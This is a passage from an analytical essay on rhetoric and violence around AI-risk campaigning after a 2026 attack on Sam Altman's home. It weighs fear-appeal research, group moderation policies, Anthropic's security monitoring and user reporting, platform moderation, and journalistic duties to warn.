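The advice to use "facts and not fear" is also little help to somebody who thinks the facts are frightening. Abrams offers Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a model because he has called for a "sober, fact-based" discussion of the risks. According to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, Moreno-Gama quoted Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his manifesto and cited his estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly. The phrase comes from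 an essay that is mostly about the good AI could do. If the report is right, Moreno-Gama drew on an executive's calm and even hopeful writing, and gentler language from campaigners would not have changed that part of his reading.

The same article contains the most direct public claim that a particular writer changed him. It describes a self-styled "curious internet nerd" who enjoyed using ChatGPT to cheat on homework and became a "crusader" after reading critics of AI such as Yudkowsky. But RealClearMarkets gives no dates for this change. The article also says the FBI hasn't released the manifesto and then describes quotations from it, so it may have confused the manifesto with the Substack posts. It cites the gunfire of 12 April as a sign that "doomers" are on a slippery slope, although an OpenAI spokesperson had told Fox News, in a report that thezvi quotes, that the incident had no connection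 to Altman.

thezvi's reply to people who want softer language is that writers should say what they believe. If a writer thinks everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, he should say so, because that is a claim about "Cause and effect" and not about anyone's guilt. thezvi accepts a flat statement of the form "if X, then Y" when the writer's probability is very high, above 90 per cent for example, and otherwise accepts a stated probability.

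This is a better rule than Abrams's because a writer can check a sentence against it. It is also stricter than it first seems. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 per cent can't write that AI will kill everyone, and a group whose members disagree about the odds shouldn't put "AI Will Kill Us All" on a banner, as Stop AI did.

Writers can also change the tone without changing the claim. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In its undated announcement *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the center's new national spokesman says that extinction means "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". Both versions describe the same outcome, and the second adds no information about how likely it is. No experiment has compared their effects on violence, so preferring the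 first is a matter of judgement.

Fewer people may notice the calmer version. Sherman said the subject had been hidden from the public "for too long" and that it was "time to get loud". Other campaigners have made the same choice. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme *SciShow* that got 1.8 million views. The newspaper describes such videos as a change of strategy for a movement that had spent a decade courting elite institutions. A bigger audience probably includes more people who are already close to violence, so campaigners who seek one have more reason to choose their words carefully.

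### Blaming the people who build AI

thezvi asks writers to give up certain phrases even when they think them accurate:

- calling people "murderers" or "evil", and especially "mass murderer" or "child murderer"
- responding to an attack with some version of "what did you expect"
- saying that AI laboratories "brought this on themselves"
- calling violence the "inevitable result" of the laboratories "not being stopped"

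He also objects to shouting at opponents or accusing them of lying without strong evidence, and he holds supporters of AI to the same standard. He thinks such language makes people angry without informing them.

"Murderer" is the most worrying word on the list, because nearly everyone thinks it right to stop a murderer by force if nothing else will work. Someone who says that a chief executive is murdering our children has gone beyond warning that the company's product may kill everyone, and has described a situation in which many people would permit violence. The word also spreads easily. Techdirt quotes a post in which Stop AI's account called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer". Habryka runs LessWrong, where many of the warnings about AI first appeared.

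The anti-abortion movement is a closer comparison here than the climate movement. Its members believe that innocent people are dying and that particular doctors are killing them. The writer Andy Masley, whom thezvi cites, draws this parallel when he urges caution in describing individuals. The campaigner in *You can't trust violence* admits that abortion clinic bombings are an exception to the rule that ideology alone seldom makes a movement violent. Attacks on American abortion clinics and their staff have killed 11 people since 1993. There is no well-documented killing of this kind by climate activists, who mostly blame industries or everyone's way of life. This difference fits the idea that accusing individuals is more dangerous than describing a disaster, but the two movements differ in too many other ways to prove it. The studies of Rwandan radio and German Facebook posts also concern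 accusations, but against ethnic groups and refugees rather than executives.

One objection is that some people deserve blame. Several heads of AI companies have said their technology might kill everyone, and they continue to build it. A writer who thinks this is indefensible would be hiding her opinion if she wrote only that "mistakes may occur". The campaigner who warned the companies about Kirchner still says their actions are "recklessly and criminally endangering all of us".

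A writer can keep most of that criticism and still follow thezvi's advice. Calling an executive "reckless" accuses him of taking a risk he has no right to take, which the evidence might support. "Murderer" also implies that he means to kill, which almost nobody believes of AI executives. It also helps to criticise a decision, give the evidence and name the court, regulator or vote that could reverse it. This makes the criticism somewhat less forceful, since readers remember villains better than decisions.

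PauseAI goes further and rejects all personal attacks. It explains in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that it considers them unethical, whether or not they would help its goals. This rule is sensible for an organisation that wants to negotiate with the people it criticises, but it would be a poor one for an investigative reporter who has found that a particular executive lied.

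### Giving readers something to do

An efficacy message is the part of a warning that tells readers what they can do and why it could work. The usual argument for including one comes from Kim Witte, a communication researcher who wanted to know why frightening messages sometimes backfire. She first set out her extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* and applied it to environmental and technological risks a few years later.

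*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that a person makes when she hears a warning. She first judges how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she ignores the rest of the message. If it frightens her, she then judges whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether she can do it (self-efficacy).

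The first judgement determines how strongly she reacts, and the second determines how she reacts. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will buy some, which Witte calls controlling the danger. Someone who thinks it is already too late will try to control her fear instead, by not thinking about cancer, denying the risk or deciding that the doctors are manipulating her. People switch from one to the other when the threat begins to seem greater than their ability to deal with it, which Witte calls the critical point. A writer who keeps making a warning more frightening without making the remedy more convincing may push readers past that point.

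| How the danger seems | The remedy seems to work | The remedy seems hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial or remote | No reaction | No reaction |
| Serious and likely | The person acts against the danger | The person denies it, avoids the subject or rejects the message |

Two of Witte's examples are relevant to warnings about AI. In 1988 American health officials announced that about 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded because they didn't think radon was a serious danger to them. This is a problem for anyone who wants warnings about AI to be less frightening, since people don't act on a warning that doesn't worry them. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear sites,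 11 per cent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

The best-known test of such messages is a 2015 meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues. They combined 127 articles with about 27,000 participants, mostly on health. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If you compared a random person who had seen the message with a random person who hadn't, the first would be closer to what it recommended about 58 times in 100. The effect was larger when the message included an efficacy statement, as Witte's model predicts. The model also predicts that frightening messages will backfire under some conditions, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found none.

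Researchers still disagree about whether frightening messages work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics argue that such messages set off defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Studies of vaccination have had mixed results. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, but the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured what people did, and in that study adding a frightening message to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

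AI is also a harder case than skin cancer or tetanus. Frightening messages seem to work better when they recommend something people do only once, but a campaign for a treaty could take years. Sunscreen works even if nobody else uses it, but no reader can prevent human extinction alone, so she has to believe that millions of other people will act too.

A bigger gap is that these studies don't measure violence. In Witte's model, a frightened and hopeless person looks away or gets angry with the messenger, but doesn't attack anybody. A man who firebombs a house might even have a strong sense of efficacy, because he thinks that violence works and that he can commit it. To restrain him, an efficacy message would have to convince him that lawful action had a better chance than an attack, and a general message of hope might not do that. Witte also counts "angry protests" by people living near a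 reactor as a way of controlling fear, whereas PauseAI regards protest as the remedy.

### Whether campaigning restrains isolated people

PauseAI claims that it makes violence less likely by giving frightened people something peaceful to do. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that without organised movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Fortune that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano told the same reporter that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

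The claim is plausible, but PauseAI doesn't cite any test of it. In the comparison by Bartlett and colleagues, Muslims with radical views who had stayed peaceful were more likely than terrorists to have joined political protests, which loosely fits the claim. But peaceful people may simply prefer protests. Kirchner is an awkward case for PauseAI and Stop AI, because he was one of the most active campaigners against AI in the country when he renounced non-violence.

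Moreno-Gama's case is hard to interpret. According to PauseAI, he spent about two years on its public server but never campaigned, attended an event or took on a role. So he had peaceful options and didn't take them up. Fortune reported that he wrote on the server in December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". He also told a podcast interviewer that people should try every peaceful method before they thought about violence, according to RealClearMarkets. If he meant that, he thought peaceful methods could run out. A reader who thinks this may take a writer's claim that politics has failed to mean that they have run out.

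PauseAI could test its own claim fairly cheaply. When more people apply to volunteer than organisers can phone in a month, it could pick at random whom to phone first. Before organisers phoned the second group, an independent researcher could ask both groups how hopeful they were and what they thought of a specific crime against an AI company. The test would measure attitudes rather than attacks, and the most isolated people might never apply. But because the order was random, a difference between the groups couldn't be explained by who was chosen to be phoned first.

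PauseAI says it offers "a vision of hope" and that a pause is "entirely achievable". But Yudkowsky has written that he doesn't expect governments to adopt his proposal, so he can't honestly promise readers that calling a politician will save them. He can say which lawful action has the best chance of working, and that an attack would reduce that chance. Exaggerated hope is also dangerous, because a campaigner who expects to win in a year may despair when he doesn't.

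The wording matters too. thezvi criticised PauseAI for writing that it "is that peaceful path" and that the world needs a pause movement to avoid extreme situations. He thought this might inflame the situation for little gain. It can sound like a warning of more violence if PauseAI doesn't get its way. PauseAI surely didn't mean that, and it could offer a peaceful path without mentioning the alternative.

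### What the groups' rules did

Condemning violence is the easiest step. The Future of Life Institute published *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) on the day of the attack, calling it "despicable and utterly indefensible". The institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, so its position matters to campaigners. Such statements make it harder for a violent man to believe that the movement secretly approves of him. But a condemnation issued after an attack comes too late to deter that attacker, and it probably won't deter someone who is already planning another.

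A rule against violence has to define it. In *You can't trust violence*, a campaigner recommends including property damage, partly because the public will call arson violent whatever activists say, and partly because people can die in fires. Stop AI's rule covers property damage, and PauseAI rejects all illegal action. According to Techdirt, both groups also forbid members from "even joking about violence".

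That last rule has a practical use, though it seems harsh. If members joke about shooting executives, moderators can't tell a joke from a plan, and someone who is serious will think others are too. But the rule also silences people who are wavering and might have listened to an argument.

When Moreno-Gama asked Stop AI whether speaking about violence would get him banned, he got "a firm 'yes'" and stopped using the group's forum, according to a statement by the group that Fortune quotes. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also ended the group's contact with a man who had just shown an interest in violence, months before the attack. The reporter who messaged him privately learned far more than the group did.

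A moderator could do the same. After giving the firm yes, she could write to the person privately, ask what he had in mind and tell him why the group rejects violence. If he named a target or seemed to be preparing something, she could report him. This would also reduce false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people on a server post something ambiguous in a year and one of them is dangerous. Reporting all 50 would report 49 harmless people to the police and might teach other members to keep quiet. But volunteers aren't trained for these conversations and might miss the dangerous person, so a group should agree beforehand on who decides and when to call the police.

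PauseAI's moderators flagged one of Moreno-Gama's 34 messages as ambiguous and warned him, though PauseAI says none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence. The group banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, until colleagues realised investigators might need them. Groups can avoid this mistake by hiding a suspect's messages from the public while keeping a copy.

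Groups can vet people who hold a role more easily than people who join a public server. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Fortune that her organisation vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages. She said of Kirchner and Reichstadter, "I kicked them out". People who are removed can carry on elsewhere, as those two did with Stop AI, so a group that removes someone dangerous should also warn anyone that person might harm. Stop AI did this when it warned AI companies about Kirchner.

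### The Center for AI Safety and its spokesman

An organisation faces a harder decision when one of its own speakers says something that sounds like approval of violence. The Center for AI Safety reportedly faced this with John Sherman, the podcaster it had appointed as its national spokesman. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *dirk's quick takes* relayed a post by Liron Shapira saying that the Center had fired Sherman, reportedly for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood how great the risk was.

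The commenters under dirk's post disagreed about what Sherman had said. One described the remarks as saying that people *should* burn down the laboratories. That would be advocating violence, whereas saying that people *would* burn them down is a prediction that a security guard could also make. Neither dirk nor the commenters quote the remark or the Center's statement in full, so their accounts don't establish which Sherman said.

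But people can take even a prediction of violence as permission. If a spokesman says that anyone who understood the danger would attack, a listener who thinks he understands it may conclude that only ignorance or cowardice is stopping him. thezvi's objection to calling violence "inevitable" applies to such predictions.

dirk thought the Center had given in to a pressure campaign and made its critics look right. One commenter replied that a speaker addresses everyone who is listening, including people who are unwell or inclined to violence, and not just the typical listener. Another answered that Sherman bore no moral responsibility because he hadn't called for violence in the near future. That borrows the American legal test for incitement and uses it to settle a moral question. But the first commenter's standard is too strict if it means avoiding anything that a disturbed person might misread,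 since he might misread a bare statement of the risk.

A spokesman has less excuse than an ordinary podcaster for predicting arson, because he speaks for other people, can prepare his words, and can describe public anger without making that prediction. If dirk's account is right, removing the spokesman was defensible, and it didn't stop him from warning about AI elsewhere.

After Kirchner disappeared, Sherman took down a podcast interview with him and a documentary about Stop AI that had about 60,000 views, according to Techdirt. He also publicly begged Kirchner not to do anything violent. Like Stephen King's withdrawal of *Rage*, the removals took away material that might encourage an imitator and left the wider argument available. Weiss-Blatt had kept copies, so researchers could still check what the two men had said.

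### Rewriting an alarming paragraph

These proposals are easier to judge when applied to a text. The following paragraph, including the company and the man, is invented:

> There is a 30 per cent chance that AI will kill every one of us, and Martin Oakes of Larkhill AI is the man who will do it. By December 2028 he will have murdered your children. He knows this and he doesn't care. The politicians are bought, the petitions have failed and nobody is coming to save us. We are out of time.

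The writer gives a 30 per cent risk and then describes the deaths as certain. A revision can keep the estimate and correct the rest:

> I think there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. Larkhill AI plans to build a system far more capable than people by the end of 2028, and nobody knows how to control one. I think that plan is reckless. Congress can still stop it. A bill to license such systems goes to committee in March, and calls from voters could win over the two undecided members. If the bill fails, we will bring it back. Attacking anyone at the company would only lose us those votes.

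| Change | Reason | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 30 per cent | The writer believes it, and readers need to know it | Judgement about honesty |
| Replaces "murdered" and "doesn't care" with "reckless" | The writer has no evidence that Oakes wants anyone dead, and the accusation makes violence look like self-defence | Judgement, with indirect support from studies of propaganda against minorities |
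| Criticises the company's plan and not Oakes | It gives an angry reader a decision to oppose, not a man to hate | Judgement |
| Turns the date of death into the company's own target date | The first date was a guess, and it told readers that they had almost no time for lawful action | Judgement |
| Adds the bill and the calls | Frightening messages persuade better when they say what people can do | Evidence on persuasion, mostly about health, but judgement that it reduces violence |
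| Admits that the bill may fail and says what happens next | It avoids false hope and doesn't treat one defeat as the end of peaceful means | Judgement |
| Says that an attack would lose votes | It answers a reader who thinks violence would help | Some evidence that violence can cost a cause support, but judgement that telling readers so restrains them |

Removing Oakes's name gives him only limited protection, because anyone can look up who runs Larkhill AI. If the article were about something Oakes himself had done, such as hiding the results of a safety test, the writer should name him and describe what he did.

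The revision is longer and less exciting than the original, so fewer people would probably share it. It also depends on there being a bill. A writer in a country where no legislator has proposed one would have to find a smaller step that she thinks is worth taking, or admit that the first task is to persuade somebody to propose a bill.

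## What AI companies, online platforms and reporters can do

AI company leaders have warned of extinction and mass unemployment to larger audiences than most campaigners reach, so advice about wording applies to them too. Companies, online platforms and reporters sometimes learn about a dangerous person before anyone else and have to decide whom to tell.

### Warnings from the companies' own leaders

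Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* cites this alongside Elon Musk's 2014 remark that "we are summoning the demon" and Dario Amodei's January 2026 line, "Humanity needs to wake up." Executives have also predicted huge job losses. In *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, Angelo (2026) recalls Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, expected AI to automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months.

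Gizmodo says such warnings are as much a sales tactic as an honest prediction. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, so investors may pay more for the company that makes it. But Altman published his 2015 warning months before he co-founded OpenAI, when he had no AI product to sell. The motive also makes little difference to a frightened reader, who may find an executive more convincing than a campaigner because the executive seems to be speaking against his own interests.

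Hours after the attack on his home, Altman published a blog post with a photograph of his husband and child, which he hoped would dissuade the next attacker. He called fear and anxiety about AI "justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also called a recent *New Yorker* profile of him "incendiary" and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", as The Decoder reported. NonZero Newsletter objected that this suggested the profile had helped cause the attack. An editor at Transformer, a newsletter about AI, made the same objection, and Altman then said he regretted some of his wording, according to The Spokesman-Review. He was right to regret it, because Moreno-Gama had probably decided to travel to California before he could have read the profile.

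### Whether companies use attacks to discredit critics

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, gave an interview to The San Francisco Standard the following week. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," he said, complaining that "doomers" had a dark view of humanity. He also mocked people who expect everyone to live by the beach and paint watercolours, and admitted that the industry had explained the benefits of AI badly. According to Spider's Web's *OpenAI po ataku na Altmana* (2026), Lehane thought it significant that PauseAI had removed some of Moreno-Gama's posts. PauseAI says a moderator was clearing a banned user's messages, as usual, until colleagues stepped in.

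Some of OpenAI's technical staff publicly disagreed with Lehane. One of them, Wolfe, called the violence terrible and thought a few "bad actors" may have encouraged it, but also thought it was bad for public debate to "lump all AI critics together as ‘doomers’", according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*.

Critics suspect that companies use attacks to make lawful criticism look dangerous. OpenAI has a motive to do so. Platformer points out that OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill, which the governor then vetoed, and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm unless it had acted recklessly or intentionally. Warnings about AI are also a commercial issue. In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer told employees that Anthropic's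 story was "built on fear".

OpenAI responds that it wants both debate and regulation. Altman welcomed "good-faith criticism" in his post, and in September Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. These statements are hard to reconcile with a plan to discredit everyone who thinks AI is dangerous. But Lehane's came five months after the interview, in which he used one unflattering word for a very mixed group of people. In the passages reporters quoted, he also didn't say which statements were irresponsible, so a campaigner who wanted to take his advice couldn't tell what to change. The evidence supports a charge of carelessness better than one of deliberate smearing.

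Amodei wrote in August 2026 that warnings from AI leaders were not the main cause of public hostility, which he called "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Polls show that many people distrust these executives, but distrust and alarming warnings could both contribute to the hostility. Lehane says the people who use AI most are the most optimistic about it, and he wants companies to explain its benefits better. But people who already like AI will use it more, so the link doesn't show that using it would reassure anyone.

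Platformer suggests that people who think they can control AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. Like PauseAI's similar claim about peaceful campaigning, this is untested. If Platformer is right, a company that lobbies against every serious bill may endanger its staff more than an executive who talks about extinction does. Executives can also follow the advice given to campaigners by giving a probability for the danger and naming a law that would let the public stop their company.

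### Threats against AI companies

On 15 April 2026, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee through the door of Anthropic's headquarters. He showed a guard an envelope marked with a senior executive's name, said the executive was "going to be killed" and said he needed to warn someone. *Public AI Blow Back*, a forum post, repeats this account from the *Wall Street Journal*'s July report on threats to the industry. Nobody was hurt and police made no arrest. The man may have been making a threat, or he may have been confused and trying to save the executive's life.

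San Francisco police have responded to several other threats against AI companies' staff. Some people applied for jobs at these companies, sometimes under false names, then posted hateful messages and threatened employees, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026). Liferaft, which monitors the internet for corporate security departments, counted seven times as many threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February. Liferaft makes its money from companies that worry about threats, and a sevenfold rise from a low number may involve few people. The attack on Altman's home also happened in that period and would have temporarily increased angry posts about him.

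Companies had started spending more on security before the attack. Nearly 40 per cent of the main technology companies reported paying to protect executives in 2025, up from about 27 per cent four years earlier. The murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024 is a more likely reason for some of that increase than anything campaigners wrote about AI. Guards are the cheaper part of this protection. The guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike over pay around the start of September 2026, and their union's president questioned whether anyone could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour.

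Some companies also want their staff to be harder to recognise. OpenAI told employees to take off their badges and avoid its logo during the alarm over Kirchner in 2025. The News International mentions similar long-standing advice, meant to stop people targeting employees, but doesn't make clear which company gave it.

But hiding a badge or a logo also protects against spies. Someone who can spot an AI engineer in a café can listen to her conversation, try to befriend her or copy her badge. Anthropic's job advertisement for an intelligence specialist lists "nation-state targeting of the AI sector" as a threat alongside terrorism and crime. So telling employees to leave company jackets at home is evidence that a company expects violence only if it gives violence as the reason.

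### Anthropic's monitoring of protests

The same job advertisement is part of the evidence that Anthropic monitors activists. Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* in September 2026 that the company was building an extensive system to watch people who oppose the rapid development of AI. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment, but he relied mostly on what its staff had said.

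In a 2025 podcast interview, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described an executive's visit to a city where activists were planning a protest. Samdesk, a company that Anthropic pays to detect risks, gave his team about an hour's notice that the organisers had brought the protest forward. The team changed the executive's route and used a service entrance at the hotel. In the same interview, an Anthropic security manager said the aim was to become "predictive and preventative".

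In July 2026 Anthropic told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracked "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". The *Journal* reported that Anthropic was already tracking several people when they became involved in incidents that the company reported to police. A month later Anthropic advertised for a specialist to track threats including "terrorism, crime, activism".

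Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* goes further than this evidence. "Pre-crime" comes from a science fiction story, and Boguslaw applied it to Anthropic. Keeping an executive away from a crowd doesn't stop anybody protesting, and following up people who make threats is ordinary security work. Neither Ellison's story nor the advertisement shows that Anthropic keeps files on peaceful campaigners or reports them to the police. The word "activism" is still worrying, because the job description puts it between crime and spying, which gives an analyst no clear point at which a lawful campaign falls outside her job.

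AI companies also have a practical reason not to treat critics as a security threat. They learned that Kirchner might be dangerous from members of Stop AI and at least one other campaigner, who phoned them. People are less likely to warn a company that they think is keeping files on them. Mauro Lubrano observes that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them, which is another reason for companies to talk to campaigners as well as watch for threats.

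Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing a rule about whom it tracks. The rule could cover people who threaten someone, follow staff home or try to get into a building, and exclude people who only join a protest or criticise the company. Its security staff could still check where a march was going and delete the information afterwards.

### Reporting chatbot users to the police

An AI company also sees what people type to its chatbot, which users may think is private. On 24 November 2026 a man in South Korea told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he would blow up the company's headquarters and send explosives as cargo. Anthropic gave his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. The police traced him through his IP address and searched his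 flat near Seoul on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby. They found no explosives. He said he had made the threat as a joke, out of frustration with Claude's answers. The police didn't formally book him, but they were still considering whether he had committed a crime.

Anthropic had already reported a man to the San Francisco police in 2025, after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told officers that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but refused to give them the conversation, citing an internal policy, so they couldn't check whether its summary was fair. The police didn't arrest him, and he later told The San Francisco Standard that he hadn't been serious. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a woman in Florida after Anthropic reported threats she had allegedly made about a sheriff's office.

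Anthropic's privacy policy lets it disclose information in an emergency if it reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical harm. The company hasn't explained why it referred the South Korean user. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy with Anthropic, because it could face significant liability if it didn't report a user and somebody died. But he warned that as AI companies "become more hated", they will feel more pressure to report people who pose no danger.

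To illustrate the possible effect of this pressure, suppose 10,000 users a year write something violent about an AI company, and ten of them mean it. Under a strict rule, the company reports nine of those ten and 2 per cent of the rest. Under a looser rule, adopted for fear of lawsuits, it reports all ten and 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users reported | 9 | 10 |
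| Harmless users reported | About 200 | About 1,000 |
| Chance that a reported user is dangerous | 4% | 1% |

Under the looser rule, police visit about 800 more harmless people to find one more dangerous person. Saving a life might be worth that if every visit were polite and brief, but a visit from armed officers can go badly wrong. Users who hear about such visits may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some users it might have calmed down.

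Anthropic was right to take the South Korean threat seriously, since the man named a place and a method. It handled that case better than the San Francisco one because it passed on what he had written. A company that reports a threat against itself is both the possible victim and the only holder of the evidence, so police need to see the relevant messages to judge the threat for themselves. The company could also publish how many users it reports to police each year and how many of them are charged. It should apply the same test to threats against its critics as to threats against its executives.

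### What platforms remove

Moreno-Gama was already in jail on 13 April, when Discord banned him for "off-platform behavior" (Fortune, 2026). The phrase suggests that Discord was reacting to the alleged attack and not to anything he had posted.

Discord prohibits threats, including indirect ones, but leaves much of the everyday moderation to the volunteers who run each server. PauseAI's volunteers saw 34 messages from Moreno-Gama, and Stop AI's saw his question about discussing violence. Neither group could see what he had written on the other's server unless it knew he used both. Discord could have compared the messages, but only if someone had given it a reason to. He made his most alarming known remark, about "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", in a private message to a reporter.

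Software that searches for dangerous words would have trouble judging that remark. In March 2025 The Verge reported that Reddit's automatic moderation tool had flagged the word "Luigi" as potentially violent even when people were discussing Nintendo's games. A human moderator can read the rest of the conversation and check whether the person has mentioned a victim, a weapon or a date.

Even human moderators can't act on plans they never see. Payton Gendron, who murdered ten people in Buffalo in 2022, recorded his plans on a private Discord server. About half an hour before the shooting, he invited other people to the server. Fifteen joined, and apparently none alerted the police. An easy way to report planned violence, and a fast response to those reports, might have helped more than a longer list of banned words.

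Platforms also have to decide what to do about people who celebrate an attack. Comments on Instagram and TikTok after the firebombing included "Finally some good news on my feed", according to Angelo. Platforms don't have to promote such comments. If they show the most popular jokes about a firebombing first, a lonely man may overestimate how many people would admire him for carrying out an attack.

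In 2025 Reddit began warning users who repeatedly upvoted violent posts. A milder option is to leave violent comments up but stop ranking them highly or recommending them. Nobody has shown that either measure prevents attacks, but both leave people free to argue that AI is dangerous. Platforms have much less reason to restrict warnings about extinction, because that would also remove statements by scientists and AI companies' own executives.

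### Whether reporters should have warned anyone

Mills and his colleagues knew about the "Luigi-ing" remark months before the attack. American law generally doesn't require people to report a crime that somebody might commit, and it has no special rule for reporters.

California does require therapists to use reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The state's Supreme Court established this duty in 1976, in a case over the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could identify as Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

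| Who learns of the danger | When the rule applies | What the rule says |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist in California | A patient seriously threatens an identifiable person | The therapist must take reasonable steps to protect that person |
| Lawyer in most US states | Death or serious injury is reasonably certain | The lawyer may break a client's confidence |
| Anthropic, under its privacy policy | It reasonably believes disclosure is needed to prevent death or serious harm | It may disclose a user's information |
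| Reporter | No general legal rule | The reporter and editor decide |

The remark alone would probably not have met the standard for therapists, because "some tech CEOs" doesn't identify a victim. A therapist also has training, a continuing relationship with the patient and some power to get him treated, all of which a reporter talking to a stranger online lacks.

Duties to warn can also do harm. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states with different laws and estimated that requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have stopped mentioning violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided the patients most likely to have them. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many ways that affect murder, but a similar duty could also lead people to stop confiding in reporters and chatbots.

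If reporters passed every violent remark to the police, extremists would stop talking to them and the public would know less about what such people believe. But reporters shouldn't promise to keep a plan for murder secret, and they can explain this before an interview begins. The remark about "Luigi-ing" justified further questions and a conversation with an editor, and perhaps somebody trained to assess threats. A named victim, a weapon or a date would have justified calling the police and warning the victim. If Moreno-Gama said nothing more specific, a reporter could defensibly have decided not to call the police, because many people were making the same joke.

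### How to report on an attacker

The best evidence that restraint in reporting can save lives comes from coverage of suicide. The World Health Organization advises reporters to tell readers where they can get help, and not to describe the method, give the story great prominence or blame the death on a single cause. In Vienna, suicides on the underground railway rose in the mid-1980s, when newspapers covered them dramatically. A suicide prevention group gave reporters guidelines in mid-1987, and coverage became much more restrained. Suicides and attempts on the railway fell by more than 80 per cent between the first and second halves of that year.

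The numbers from one city's railway are small, and some fall was likely after an unusually bad period, but they stayed low for years. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and Gernot Sonneck (2007) later estimated that Austria as a whole had 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 149. The effect was largest in regions where newspapers cooperated most, which makes it less likely that something else caused the fall.

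Guidelines for reporting on attackers have less evidence behind them. The parents of a man murdered in the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, founded No Notoriety, a campaign that asks reporters to limit their use of a killer's name and picture. The criminologists Adam Lankford and Eric Madfis (2018) recommend leaving out names and photographs but reporting everything else. The advice makes sense because some attackers want to be famous. But attacks are rare and few news organisations consistently withhold names, so researchers can't tell whether doing so prevents attacks.

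Moreno-Gama's remark gives the advice some support, because he used Mangione's first name as a verb and expected a stranger to understand it. But publishing a name lets readers follow a prosecution and check what the police say, and it protects other people from false rumours. A sensible compromise is to use the name where the story needs it, leave it out of headlines and avoid flattering photographs.

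Reporters have less reason to publish an attacker's manifesto. Newspapers printed Kaczynski's in 1995 partly so that somebody might recognise the author, but that reason doesn't apply when the police already have a suspect. Reporters can summarise the document and quote a few words as evidence of motive. They should leave out the names and addresses of targets, and any detail that would help someone copy the attack.

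The advice against giving a single cause for a suicide is also useful for reporting on attacks. Early headlines called Moreno-Gama an "AI doomer", which attributed the attack to his beliefs before anyone had examined his mental health or his interest in Mangione. Reporters could have described his fear of extinction as one possible reason and added that most people who share that fear are peaceful.

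Reporters could also write about people who considered violence and decided against it. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2010) found that suicides in Austria tended to fall slightly after articles about people who had thought of killing themselves but found another way to cope. Nobody has tested whether similar stories would discourage an attack on an AI company. A simple first step would be to interview someone who once shared Moreno-Gama's despair and can explain what changed his mind.
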